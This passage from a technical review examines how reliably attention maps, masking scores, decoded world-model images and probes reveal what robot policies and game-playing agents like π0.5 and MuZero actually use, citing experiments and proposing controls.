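Zhang and colleagues used this difference to repair π0.5 without retraining it. The model starts with random movements and adjusts them in small steps, each time predicting a velocity v, which is the direction and size of the next adjustment. At every step, the researchers also compute the velocity under each cut. The difference that the grounding cut makes is v_g, and the difference that the direct cut makes is v_d. They then replace v with

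v + 5v_g − v_d,

which amplifies the influence of grounding and removes that of the direct pathway. For grounding, they used a narrower cut that blocks only the names of objects in the main camera's image.

Over ten tasks with moved objects, the unmodified model reached the object in 22.0% of episodes and completed the task in 16.6%. The repair raised these figures to 52.6% and 40.8%, while success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The repair worked best where the name attention picked out the right object. It added 21 to 36 reaches in 50 episodes for the soup, butter, chocolate pudding and orange juice, each of which got more attention from its own name than from any other object's name. It added no reaches for the barbecue sauce, which didn't get the most attention from its own name. In π0, the repair produced only 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

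A different repair, strengthening the whole instruction, strengthened the shortcut along with the grounding. Someone who saw only the attention map might try it because the network seems to connect the name with the right object. An earlier method called CAG does this by amplifying the difference between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. It helped with the orange juice, but reaches for the soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50. Most of the gripper's first closes were on the butter, which stood where the soup had been in training.

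### Attention and causal tests in VLA-Trace

Two studies from May 2026 also compared attention with interventions. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA, an older VLA that outputs its action tokens one at a time. They first measured attention from the action tokens to the image on LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks. About 63% of π0.5's attention and 59% of OpenVLA's fell on the robot and the relevant objects. The most attended patch was in those regions 63% of the time for π0.5 and 96% for OpenVLA.

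These figures suggest that both policies rely on the right things and that OpenVLA's focus is sharper, but a share of 63% is impressive only if the robot and the objects cover much less than 63% of the image. The figures also don't show what happens when the action tokens are cut off from the image or the text, which Shi and colleagues tested.

| Task group | π0.5, no cut | π0.5, no image | π0.5, no text | OpenVLA, no cut | OpenVLA, no image | OpenVLA, no text |
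|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 93.5% | 0% | 39% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Goal | 96% | 4% | 96.5% | 74.5% | 16% | 0% |
| Spatial | 98.5% | 0% | 99% | 75.5% | 44% | 0% |
| Object | 99.5% | 0% | 98% | 74% | 32.5% | 0% |

Without direct access to the image, π0.5 fails almost completely, while OpenVLA keeps part of its success in three of the four groups. OpenVLA, whose attention is more sharply focused, therefore depends less on that access at this stage. Its text tokens come after the image tokens and can attend to them, so they may pass on visual information. The comparison is loose, though, because the attention figures come from LIBERO-10, where both models fail without direct access to the image.

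Most of π0.5's drop to 39% without text came from removing tokens that have no meaning for the task. Success on LIBERO-10 was 86% when Shi and colleagues removed only the words of the instruction, but 57.5% when they removed only a start marker and a line break.

Hiding the instruction's words from the action tokens lowered π0.5's performance by only 1.3 percentage points, averaged over the four groups. Shi and colleagues classify this pathway as non-essential, which is right for familiar scenes, and Zhang and colleagues found the same. But once the objects have moved, the pathway often determines where the arm goes. Interventions can also mislead researchers who run them only in situations where the competing influences agree.

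Shi and colleagues also covered parts of the camera images. Painting the target object in the background colour lowered π0.5's average success by 76 points and OpenVLA's by 48. Painting over the whole robot lowered π0.5's by 56 points and OpenVLA's by 69. OpenVLA depends more on seeing the robot than on seeing the target, but a combined attention score for "robot and objects" does not show this difference. As with the Atari agents, the result depends on how the parts are covered. Painting π0.5's gripper in the background colour lowered success by 53 points, but painting it black lowered it by only 7, perhaps because a black shape still shows where the gripper is.

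Finally, they changed the objects named in the instructions. Asking for a frying pan instead of a moka pot lowered the success rate from 75% to 30%, but some other edits, such as naming ketchup instead of tomato sauce, had little effect (60% against 55%). Shi and colleagues conclude that the text has only a limited influence and that the policy often keeps to the original task.

### A score based on masking

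Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, propose an alternative to attention maps.

They blur 100 random combinations of regions in each image and score each region by how far the predicted movement shifts, on average, when the blur covers it. This is close to RISE, one of the methods in the Atari comparison, but it measures changes in a robot's predicted movement.

To test the score, they altered the background in 1,000 episodes in three ways and checked whether the map changed most when the predicted movement did. The correlations were 0.78, 0.64 and 0.72 for their score, compared with 0.64, 0.49 and 0.56 for attention. This is some evidence for the masking score, but the test favours it because the score itself measures how far movements shift, and one of the three alterations covers the background with the same kind of random blurred mask the score uses.

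The attention in this comparison also differs from that in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took it from the last layer of π0.5's vision encoder, which processes the image before the instruction comes in, so the map can't depend on which object the instruction names. The result is therefore weak evidence about name attention, which follows the requested object.

The researchers also calculated how much of the top-scoring tenth of each map lay on irrelevant background, and compared this with the policy's success on 41 tasks. The correlation was −0.77, so the policy tended to fail more on tasks where the background had more influence. A measure that predicts failure could be useful to an overseer even if it doesn't identify the cause. But the researchers tried five cut-offs and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. Unfamiliar tasks could also explain part of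 the correlation, since they may make the policy fail more often and make its maps more diffuse. The policy succeeded on 59% of attempts at tasks from its training and 24% at new ones.

Computing the masking score takes about 5.2 seconds per time step, while the policy predicts a movement in 0.08 seconds, so the score is too slow to use while the robot is moving. It also covers only the image, so, like an attention map, it can't reveal an instruction shortcut.

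A policy's reliance on the camera image can vary between settings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework*, blanked out either the camera images or the robot's information about its own position, and compared how far each change shifted the predicted movement. For X-VLA, the image accounted for 29.6% of the total effect on LIBERO and 93.4% in another simulated environment. The exact shares are uncertain because a blank image is unlike anything in training. An attention map scaled to its own average can look equally bright in both environments despite this difference.

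## Decoded MuZero states that leave out the ball

A saliency or attention map leaves the scene visible, but a decoded image can leave out whole objects. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a version of MuZero that scores well at Breakout, although the images decoded from its latents don't show the ball.

### Planning without a picture

MuZero learns three functions, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

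- The representation function turns the recent screens into a latent.
- The dynamics function takes a latent and a candidate action, and computes the expected reward and the next latent.
- The prediction function computes a policy and a value estimate from any latent.

To choose an action, MuZero searches a tree of possible futures. It starts from the latent of the current screen, uses the dynamics function to compute the latent that would follow an action, and evaluates that latent with the prediction function. The evaluation helps determine which branch it extends next. In the original experiments, MuZero ran 50 of these simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. MuZero is more likely to choose an action the more often the search tries it.

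During training, the model predicts five steps ahead along a recorded game, and the loss adds up its errors in the reward, the value and the policy at each step. The loss has no term for reconstructing the screen, so, as Schrittwieser and colleagues point out, the latent doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the screen or to match the true state of the game.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise account of what such a model has to get right. Planning relies on the Bellman update, which re-estimates the value of a state s by looking one step ahead:

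T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here A is the action that policy π chooses, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, v is the current value function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions v, if they produce the same update for every pair of policy and function.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a room where a torch is lit half the time. The torch has no effect on the game, so the room is worth 4 either way. With γ = 0.9, the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. A model in which the torch is always lit also gives 4.6, so it is value equivalent to the real game for this function. But if the set of functions also includes one that is 1 for a lit torch and 0 for an unlit one, the updates for that function are 1.45 for the real game and 1.9 for the model, so the model is no longer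 value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only a perfect model of the environment is left.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names MuZero as one of the systems that owe their success to value equivalence. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the benefit as being able to ignore aspects of the environment that are unrelated to the task. An image decoded from such a model might show a decorative torch as always lit, and the error would not affect the agent's play. Value equivalence is therefore a good reason to expect decoded images to get decoration wrong or omit it. It doesn't explain a missing ball in Breakout, because the rewards depend on whether the paddle hits the ball.

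### Adding a decoder to the training

Guei and colleagues added a decoder to MuZero while it was learning, instead of fitting one to a finished agent. They trained agents on Go (on a 9 × 9 board), Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder loss is

L_d = Σₖ ℓ(o_{t+k}, ô_{t+k}),

where o_{t+k} is the real screen k steps after time t, ô_{t+k} is the image decoded from the latent that the model predicted for that step, ℓ measures the difference between them, and k runs from 0 to 5. They multiplied this loss by a weight and added it to MuZero's usual loss. The weight was 1 for the board games and 25 for the Atari games, whose screens are harder to reproduce. For the Atari games they also added a consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the predicted latents and the latents computed from the real screens.

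| Game | Score with decoder | Score without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo rating) | 1,088.74 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku (Elo rating) | 1,048.96 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,528.70 | 3,732.80 |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

The Elo ratings measure strength relative to the agent without a decoder, whose rating the researchers fixed at 1,000. The lead in Go corresponds to winning about five out of eight games. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder makes no significant difference to how well MuZero plays. Since they compare single agents, most of the rating differences could be due to chance.

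The Breakout and Pong agents play well (the maximum in Pong is 21). The Ms. Pac-Man agent is much weaker than MuZero can be. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues trained MuZero on a larger scale in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and reached a median score of about 45,000, ten times this agent's score.

### What is missing, and how the pictures decay

The researchers first decoded latents computed directly from real screens, with no prediction involved. In positions from late in training, the stones on the Go and Gomoku boards were mostly in the right places. The outlines in the Atari games generally matched too, but the Breakout images had no ball and none of the moving figures in Ms. Pac-Man were clear. The ball in Pong was visible but blurred. These observations come from sample frames. The researchers also averaged the pixel error over 500 games,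 but an object as small as a ball barely affects that average.

They then used the dynamics function to predict further ahead and decoded the results. The board images stayed clear for the first few steps but had blurred by step 20. The Atari images deteriorated sooner, especially the small moving objects, and even the paddle and bricks in Breakout became blurry. Five steps ahead, the decoded Atari screens still followed the real game, but predictions made from the start of the game drifted away from it, as one would expect of a model trained to predict only five steps ahead.

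A blurry decoded board can suggest that MuZero's search has failed when its value estimates are still accurate. In Gomoku, Guei and colleagues decoded the latents inside a search tree and found impossible positions, such as ones in which White completes a row after Black has already won. MuZero never learns that the game is over, so its search continues past the end. The decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the value estimates still predicted the winner accurately for about ten steps beyond the end of the game.

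### How planning copes with the errors

Guei and colleagues' explanation for MuZero's success despite inaccurate predictions is that its search averages many value estimates. If the true value of an action is μ and each estimate has an error δₜ, the average of n estimates is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ)/n.

In Go, single value estimates became worse as the model predicted further ahead, but averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors. This is probably because the model overestimated some values and underestimated others, so the errors offset each other. Errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.2, for example, average to zero. This explanation works less well in Pong, where the errors stayed within a limited range but averaging made no significant difference.

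Go and Gomoku agents improved with more search simulations and Pong agents stayed the same, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search used thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated errors eventually mislead the search in those two games.

None of this can explain how the agent copes with the missing ball. The ball is already absent from images decoded from the first latent, before any prediction. Every later latent in the search is computed from that one and the candidate actions, so averaging can reduce prediction errors but can't restore information that the first latent lacks. MuZero also needs little search to act well in Atari games. Hamrick and colleagues found that Ms. Pac-Man agents that used search only during training kept about 92% of the full agent's score.

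### Two explanations for the missing ball

One explanation for the missing ball is that the latent has no information about it. The other is that the latent has this information, but the decoder didn't learn to draw the ball because doing so would have reduced its training loss too little.

The second is plausible because the ball is tiny. It measures 2 × 4 pixels on the original 160 × 210 screen. Guei and colleagues shrank the screen to 96 × 96, which reduces the ball to about 1.2 × 1.8 pixels, or 0.024% of the image.

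If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the loss is the mean squared error, leaving out even a pure white ball on a black background adds only 0.00024 to the loss. An error of 0.015 in every pixel, about 4 of the usual 255 brightness levels, adds about as much, and no viewer would notice it. The weight of 25 makes pictures matter more relative to rewards and values, but it doesn't increase the ball's share of the picture loss.

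The penalty is even weaker if the latent encodes the ball's position only approximately. If ten separate positions are equally likely, the decoder minimizes the squared error by drawing the ball in all ten at a tenth of its brightness, which is too faint to notice on a screen full of bright bricks.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ball in Pong is just as small and the decoder does draw it, if blurrily. Pong's ball is brighter and there is little else on the screen to learn, which may account for the difference. The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are much larger than either ball but are still unclear in the decoded images. The Ms. Pac-Man agent plays poorly by MuZero's standards, so its latents may really contain little about where the ghosts are.

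The first explanation is very unlikely for Breakout. The screen can influence MuZero's choice of action only through the latent. Breakout has no opponent whose paddle could reveal where the ball is, and a memorized routine would soon fail because MuZero chooses its actions partly at random in the games that produced these scores. If the agent still keeps returning the ball, its latent almost certainly contains some information about the ball.

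To choose between left and right, the agent may need to know only where the ball will come down relative to the paddle, not the ball's current position. Balls at many different heights and angles come down in the same place, so a latent that kept only the landing point would support good play but lack the information needed to draw the ball in the right place. Both explanations would then be partly right, because the latent would lack the ball's position but contain what the agent needs to know about the ball.

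### An experiment to separate them

An experimenter could freeze the trained agent and fit a new decoder whose loss weights each of the ball's pixels about 4,200 times as heavily as any other pixel, so that the ball counts as much as the rest of the picture. If the new decoder draws the ball in the right place in games it hasn't seen, the latent contained the ball's position and the original decoder left the ball out because of its loss. Some test frames should have the ball moved far from the paddle, because a good player keeps the paddle near the ball's path and a decoder could otherwise partly guess the ball's position from the paddle's.

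If the ball doesn't appear this time either, the latent may still encode something about it. The experimenter could test this by moving the ball in the game and watching the agent's policy. Unlike the first experiment, this also tests whether the agent's action depends on the ball. MuZero's input in this study includes the last eight frames, so the experimenter would have to move the ball in all eight, along a path it could really take, and change nothing else. If the probabilities of moving left and right change, the latent must encode something about the ball, even if no decoder shows it. If they stay the same wherever the ball goes, the agent must be using some other cue.

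### A decoder that changes what it shows

Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the agent, so the decoded images show the latents of an agent that also learned to produce images. Those latents may differ from an ordinary MuZero's.

Similar scores don't rule out such a difference. Hamrick and colleagues added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments. The agents had to reproduce the screen in the puzzle game Sokoban and a simplified Pac-Man, and a list of physical measurements in three simulated control tasks. Final performance changed little, but the agents learned faster early in training in every environment except one.

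The one marked change in scores came in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum. A version of MuZero that used search only to compute its training targets earned no reward there without the reconstruction loss, but learned to earn rewards with it. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that reconstruction makes the model more accurate without changing the role of planning. The improvement also means that adding the decoder changed the model it was supposed to reveal.

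In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder loss, with and without the consistency loss. The table shows the scores.

| Decoder weight | 0 | 1 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With consistency loss | 383.17 | 384.12 | 382.47 | 358.90 | 359.39 |
| Without consistency loss | not reported | 350.90 | 351.47 | 330.61 | 367.12 |

The decoded images were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or less and substantially better at 25 and above, but the scores did not improve along with the images. The agent with the highest score had a weight of 1, and the researchers see no clear trend in the scores. Among agents trained with the consistency loss, those with heavier weights scored about 24 points lower, which could mean that improving the images slightly hurt performance. But the agents trained without that loss don't show the same pattern, and one agent per setting is too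 few to tell.

### When the encoder learns only from pixels

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) described the opposite arrangement in an earlier paper, also called *World Models*. They first trained an encoder and decoder to reproduce game screens, using squared pixel error and a term that limits how much information the latent can hold. They then trained a small controller that received these latents and the memory of a network that predicted the next latent. The encoder never learned which parts of the screen affected the score.

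The reconstructions included detailed but irrelevant brick patterns on the side walls in the shooting game Doom, yet left out road tiles that matter to the task in a car-racing game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that an encoder trained this way gets no information about what will be useful. They suggest training the encoder together with a model that predicts rewards, although it would then be harder to reuse for other tasks.

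Here a missing object is stronger evidence that the latent lacks it than it is in MuZero, because the same pixel loss shaped both the latent and the picture. A loss that barely penalizes leaving the tiles out of the picture also does little to make the latent encode them. The racing agent still scored an average of 906, above the 900 required to solve the task, so it either didn't need the tiles or got enough information about the road from the rest of the latent.

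### Does reconstruction help control?

Recent studies disagree about whether learning to reproduce the screen makes agents better. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict its next latent without reconstruction. The model succeeded 96% of the time on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. Adding a decoder loss lowered success to 86%, with a spread of about 7.5 points between runs. They suggest that reconstruction makes the latent retain visual details irrelevant to control.

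Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*. They kept a robot policy fixed and used a latent world model to train a small additional policy that corrects the robot's movements. On the longer LIBERO tasks, the robot improved more when they trained the world model with a decoder. They argue that planning, as in *LeWorldModel*, benefits from compact latents, while learning a policy may benefit from richer ones.

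That distinction doesn't fit the results for MuZero, which also plans but did about as well with reconstruction as without it. *UniZero* (2024), which describes a transformer-based successor to MuZero, likewise found that a decoder loss had a negligible effect in Pong and in a memory task.

How each system uses its latents may explain the results better. *LeWorldModel* chooses the actions whose predicted latent has the smallest squared distance to the latent of a goal image. Every visual detail in the latent adds to that distance, whether or not it matters for the task. MuZero compares predicted rewards and values, and Tang and colleagues' policy learns from rewards, so both can learn to ignore irrelevant details. Researchers could test this explanation by training one world model with and without a decoder loss, then checking whether the loss has a different effect when the agent plans by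 distance than when it plans by predicted value.

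## Decoders trained after the agent: how much of the picture the decoder supplies

A decoder can leave out something the latent contains, which is probably part of why the ball was missing from the Breakout images. It can also fill gaps in the latent with what frames usually look like, and the viewer then can't tell how much of the picture came from the agent. This decoder-capacity confound gets worse as decoders become more powerful.

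### Pictures of LePlanner's plans

In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) fitted decoders to an already trained world model, the LeWorldModel of Maes and colleagues. Its encoder turns each frame of 224 × 224 pixels into a latent of 192 numbers. The LePlanner controller proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the resulting latents, and revises the plan three times to bring them closer to the latent of a goal image.

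To see what the controller "imagined", the researchers trained one decoder for TwoRooms, in which an agent must pass through a doorway to reach a target, and another for Push-T. The decoders play no part in control, so none of the reported success rates depend on them.

The researchers compared each decoder with the mean image, which is the average of all the frames in the dataset. The table shows the mean squared errors.

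| Task | Test frames | Decoder | Mean image | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRooms | New episodes | 0.000006 | 0.00193 | 324 |
| Push-T | Split frame by frame | 0.00068 | 0.00482 | 7.1 |
| Push-T | 256 fresh frames | 0.00128 | 0.00473 | 3.7 |

The mean image is a useful baseline because it has the lowest squared error of any fixed picture, so a decoder that ignored the latent could do no better on new frames. By this measure, the TwoRooms decoder accounts for 99.7% of the variation between frames and the Push-T decoder for 73% on the fresh frames. The higher Push-T result, 86%, is probably inflated because neighbouring frames in an episode look almost identical, and a frame-by-frame split can put them in both the training and test sets.

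Bansal and colleagues describe the TwoRooms decoder as nearly exact. They advise using the Push-T images only for object positions and rough geometry, and warn against treating blur as evidence about the world model. Results from Maes and colleagues support this advice. They used a small neural network to estimate the T-shaped block's angle from latents of the same kind, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.990 with the true angles. The latent therefore contains the block's angle quite precisely, even though the decoded block is blurry.

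The researchers also show three pictures for each step of a plan: the actual frame, the image decoded from that frame's own latent, and the image decoded from the predicted latent. They attribute any difference between the first two to the decoder and any further difference in the third to the world model's prediction. This comparison is much better than showing the third picture alone, but it doesn't fully separate the errors. The first two pictures can also differ because the encoder discarded information that no decoder could restore.

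Even with an excellent decoder, it is easy to misinterpret the picture. In one TwoRooms plan, the prediction was accurate for the first block of five actions and then went badly wrong, though the real agent still reached the target. According to the caption, the imagined agent stalls at the dividing wall while the real one goes through the doorway. The main text gives nearly the opposite explanation, that the imagined agent crosses a wall when it shouldn't. The later blocks were also incomplete and padded, so their errors aren't comparable with the first block's.

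### Average pictures and sampled pictures

What a decoder does with missing information depends on how engineers train it. If they minimize the squared error between the frame x and the decoded image f(z), the best possible decoder is

f(z) = E[x | z],

the average of all the frames that could have produced the latent z, weighted by how likely they are. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, call this the expected pre-image. For a single pixel that is white with probability p and otherwise black, a decoder that outputs brightness v has an expected error of p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v², which is smallest at v = p.

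A generative decoder, such as a diffusion model, instead samples one of the frames that fit the latent. The result looks like a real frame even if the latent doesn't determine its details.

Suppose a white ball on a black screen is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the latent has no information about which side. If the ball covers one pixel, the two decoders produce the following pictures.

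| Picture | Left pixel | Right pixel | Error if ball is on the left | Error if ball is on the right | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sample with the ball on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Sample with the ball on the right | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first decoder shows two half-bright balls, which no real frame contains, so the viewer can see that something is uncertain. The second shows one sharp ball, which is in the wrong place half the time, and its mean squared error is twice as large. In general, a sample has twice the mean squared error of the average frame, because the sample and the true frame vary independently around that average with equal variance, and the two variances add.

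The sharp picture looks better but is less accurate. Drawing several samples from the same latent would reveal the problem, because some would show the ball in one place and some in the other. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applies a similar idea to a method that searches for an image matching a given representation. Starting the search from different random images produces different reconstructions, partly because the representation ignores the details in which they differ.

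Averaging doesn't always leave a visible sign that information is missing. If the ball is on the left in 95% of the training frames, the average picture shows an almost fully bright ball on the left, even though the latent has no information about the ball. The picture would be right in most ordinary frames and wrong when the ball is on the right, which may be when an overseer most needs it to be right.

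Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on features computed from greyscale versions of photographs, so the features contained no colour. The decoders still often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, because they had learned what such things usually look like. They left areas grey where they couldn't predict a colour, as with some of the people. Occasionally they produced the wrong colour. A viewer who saw only a green lawn might wrongly conclude that the features encode green.

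### False details without a bad decoder

Better training can't remove all such errors. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) studies the reconstruction of images from incomplete measurements. If two different images give almost the same measurement, a decoder that reproduces one of them perfectly will add its details to the reconstruction of the other. The paper proves that any decoder whose pictures are consistent with the measurements and vary little from one sample to the next will add some small false details.

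In the ball example, the two possible frames are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so any picture is at least 0.71 away from one of them. The picture with two half-bright balls achieves this minimum, but only because it isn't a possible frame. A decoder restricted to realistic frames has to output one of the two, so its error is either 0 or 1.41.

Iagaru and colleagues' bounds depend on how the measurements are produced, not on the decoder. In an agent, the encoder produces them. An experimenter could therefore, without training a decoder, search for pairs of frames with nearly identical latents and look at how the frames differ. A decoder would have to guess those differences.

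False details can be hard to notice in a good picture. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of software that speeds up MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and some of the artefacts resembled signs of disease.

Decoding a predicted latent adds another difficulty, because the decoder learned from the latents of real frames and a predicted latent may be unlike any of them. In *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that small amounts of noise in a latent can cause severe artefacts in the decoded image, particularly when the latent has many dimensions. They attribute this to noise in directions along which real latents never vary, which the decoder never learned to handle.

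The decoder may therefore exaggerate a small prediction error in LePlanner's third picture. The risk is probably lower in LePlanner, which uses 192 numbers for a whole frame, than in their system, which uses 768 for each patch of an image. They address the problem by training the decoder further on noisy latents. This makes its pictures more stable, but a decoder trained to ignore small deviations may also hide real prediction errors from an overseer.

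### Convincing pictures from shuffled brain scans

Brain research has measured a case in which a generative decoder supplied most of the content. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two methods that use a brain scan to reconstruct the photograph a person is looking at. Both methods translate the scan into features, including those from CLIP, a network that relates images to text, and then use a diffusion model to generate a picture from them.

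They took the scans for a set of test photographs and shuffled the values at each point in the brain across the photographs, which destroyed any connection between the scans and what the person had seen. With one of the methods, they generated five pictures from each shuffled scan and kept the one most similar to the real photograph, as that method's developers had done with unshuffled scans. Some of the results still looked like convincing reconstructions.

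The diffusion model made the pictures realistic, but choosing the best of five also helped, because the choice used the real photograph. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a formula for this effect. If a picture generated without any relevant information has probability γ of looking right, the best of m independent attempts looks right with probability

1 − (1 − γ)^m.

With γ = 2%, an illustrative figure, the probability rises to about 10% for five attempts and 33% for twenty.

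With the real, unshuffled scans, Shirakawa and colleagues found that the CLIP features predicted from a scan were almost always closer to those of at least one of 8,859 training photographs than to those of the correct photograph. Requiring the correct photograph to be the closest is a strict test, since one similar training photograph is enough to fail it, but features from an older image classifier did moderately well.

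The photographs explain much of the apparent success. They fell into about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in training and testing. A method could do well by recognizing the group and generating a typical picture of it. When the researchers removed one group from training, the translated features often never matched the correct group.

Linear translation makes this kind of failure likely. The predicted features are a weighted sum of the training features,

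ŷ = Σᵢ mᵢ yᵢ,

where yᵢ are the features of training photograph i and the scan determines the weights mᵢ. If the training features vary in only a few directions, so do the predictions, whatever the person is looking at. The researchers call this output dimension collapse. On another dataset, the two methods turned simple geometric shapes into realistic pictures that looked very different from the shapes.

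Finally, Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators the photographs' true features, as if the translation from the brain were perfect. The generated pictures had the right subject but not the right appearance. This check resembles LePlanner's decoding of a real frame's own latent, and it shows the best result a viewer could hope for.

They conclude that these reconstructions are mainly a mixture of classification and hallucination. An older method without a diffusion model gave less realistic but more faithful pictures on both datasets. Some of the researchers had helped develop that method, so they had a stake in the comparison, but the shuffling result doesn't depend on the comparison. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes the same process as gradual, with a weaker brain signal bringing the output closer to the generator's typical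 picture for the category without making it any less fluent.

### Judging accuracy instead of realism

Kamitani and Shirakawa use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a convincing picture indicates a genuine reconstruction. The ratio is the probability that a genuine reconstruction looks convincing divided by the probability that a spurious one does. In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so the ratio is only 1.06. If the test is instead whether a reconstruction can be matched to the true image among 100 candidates, a genuine one might pass 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, which gives a ratio of 90.

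Making a picture sharper can't add information about the original scene. The decoder gets all its information about a particular frame from the latent, and by the data-processing inequality, later processing can only preserve or lose that information.

The candidates in such a test have to be similar enough to one another. For an agent in TwoRooms, they should be frames with the same walls and different agent positions, because if the walls differed, a reconstruction of the walls alone would be enough to identify the correct frame. The measure of similarity also has to be independent of the decoder. Kamitani and Shirakawa report that reconstructions from CLIP features were closer to the correct image than to one other image in about 75% of comparisons when similarity was measured with CLIP, against 50% by chance. When similarity was measured on pixels, the same reconstructions did little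 better than chance.

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) face a similar problem in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*. They treat reconstruction quality as a direct measure of how much information an image encoder preserves, and find that SigLIP2 preserves more than its predecessor SigLIP. They use the same decoder design for both encoders, which makes the comparison fairer. But one of their two quality metrics uses SigLIP2 to measure the similarity between the original and the reconstruction, so it may favour details that SigLIP2 encodes. The other metric uses CLIP, which is more independent.

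### Controls for a decoder

The shuffled brain scans suggest a simple control for agents. The experimenter replaces one frame's latent with another's and compares the decoded picture with the original frame. Whatever still matches, such as the walls, doesn't depend on the original frame's latent.

A stronger control is to retrain the decoder on shuffled pairs of latents and frames. A decoder trained on squared error then learns to produce roughly the mean image. A generative decoder learns to produce random realistic frames, which may look as good as its usual pictures, so the experimenter has to compare the positions of objects rather than the general appearance.

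A decoder that does better than the mean image may still have inferred one object from another. In Push-T, for example, the pusher's position helps predict the block's. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to control for such inference in language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer when an experimenter copies them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing where in the reasoning a state came from.

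To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, so the states contained information about success beyond their position. For Push-T, an experimenter could similarly shuffle latents among frames in which the pusher is in the same place. If the intact latents give a better picture of the block than the shuffled ones, they contain information about the block beyond what the pusher's position reveals.

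A third control replaces the trained encoder with an untrained one. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) and *Randomness in Deconvolutional Networks for Visual Representation* (2017) report more accurate reconstructions from a VGG network with random weights than from a trained one. The second paper explains that the trained network discards details it doesn't need for classification. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, as is a good interpretability score for a sparse autoencoder.

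*Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) uses the term "attribution problem" for the uncertainty about what comes from the encoder and what comes from the decoder. To avoid this problem, Liu sorts the latents of a frozen video model into eight groups instead of decoding pictures, and argues that any structure must then come from what the video model learned. The groups do differ between types of action. But freezing the model only ensures that the grouping doesn't change the model. An untrained encoder also preserves differences between videos, so it would have been a more informative baseline than the random noise Liu used.

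The experimenter can also vary the decoder. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows the same test frame decoded at several stages of training a decoder on LeWorldModel's latents. The image becomes more accurate as training continues, although the latent never changes. The decoder could be extracting more of the information in the latent or learning what frames usually look like. Repeating the measurement with decoders of different sizes, and running the shuffled control at each size, would help distinguish these explanations.

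### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers who use probes on language models have tried to measure how much the probe itself contributes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from its vector in ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

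| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

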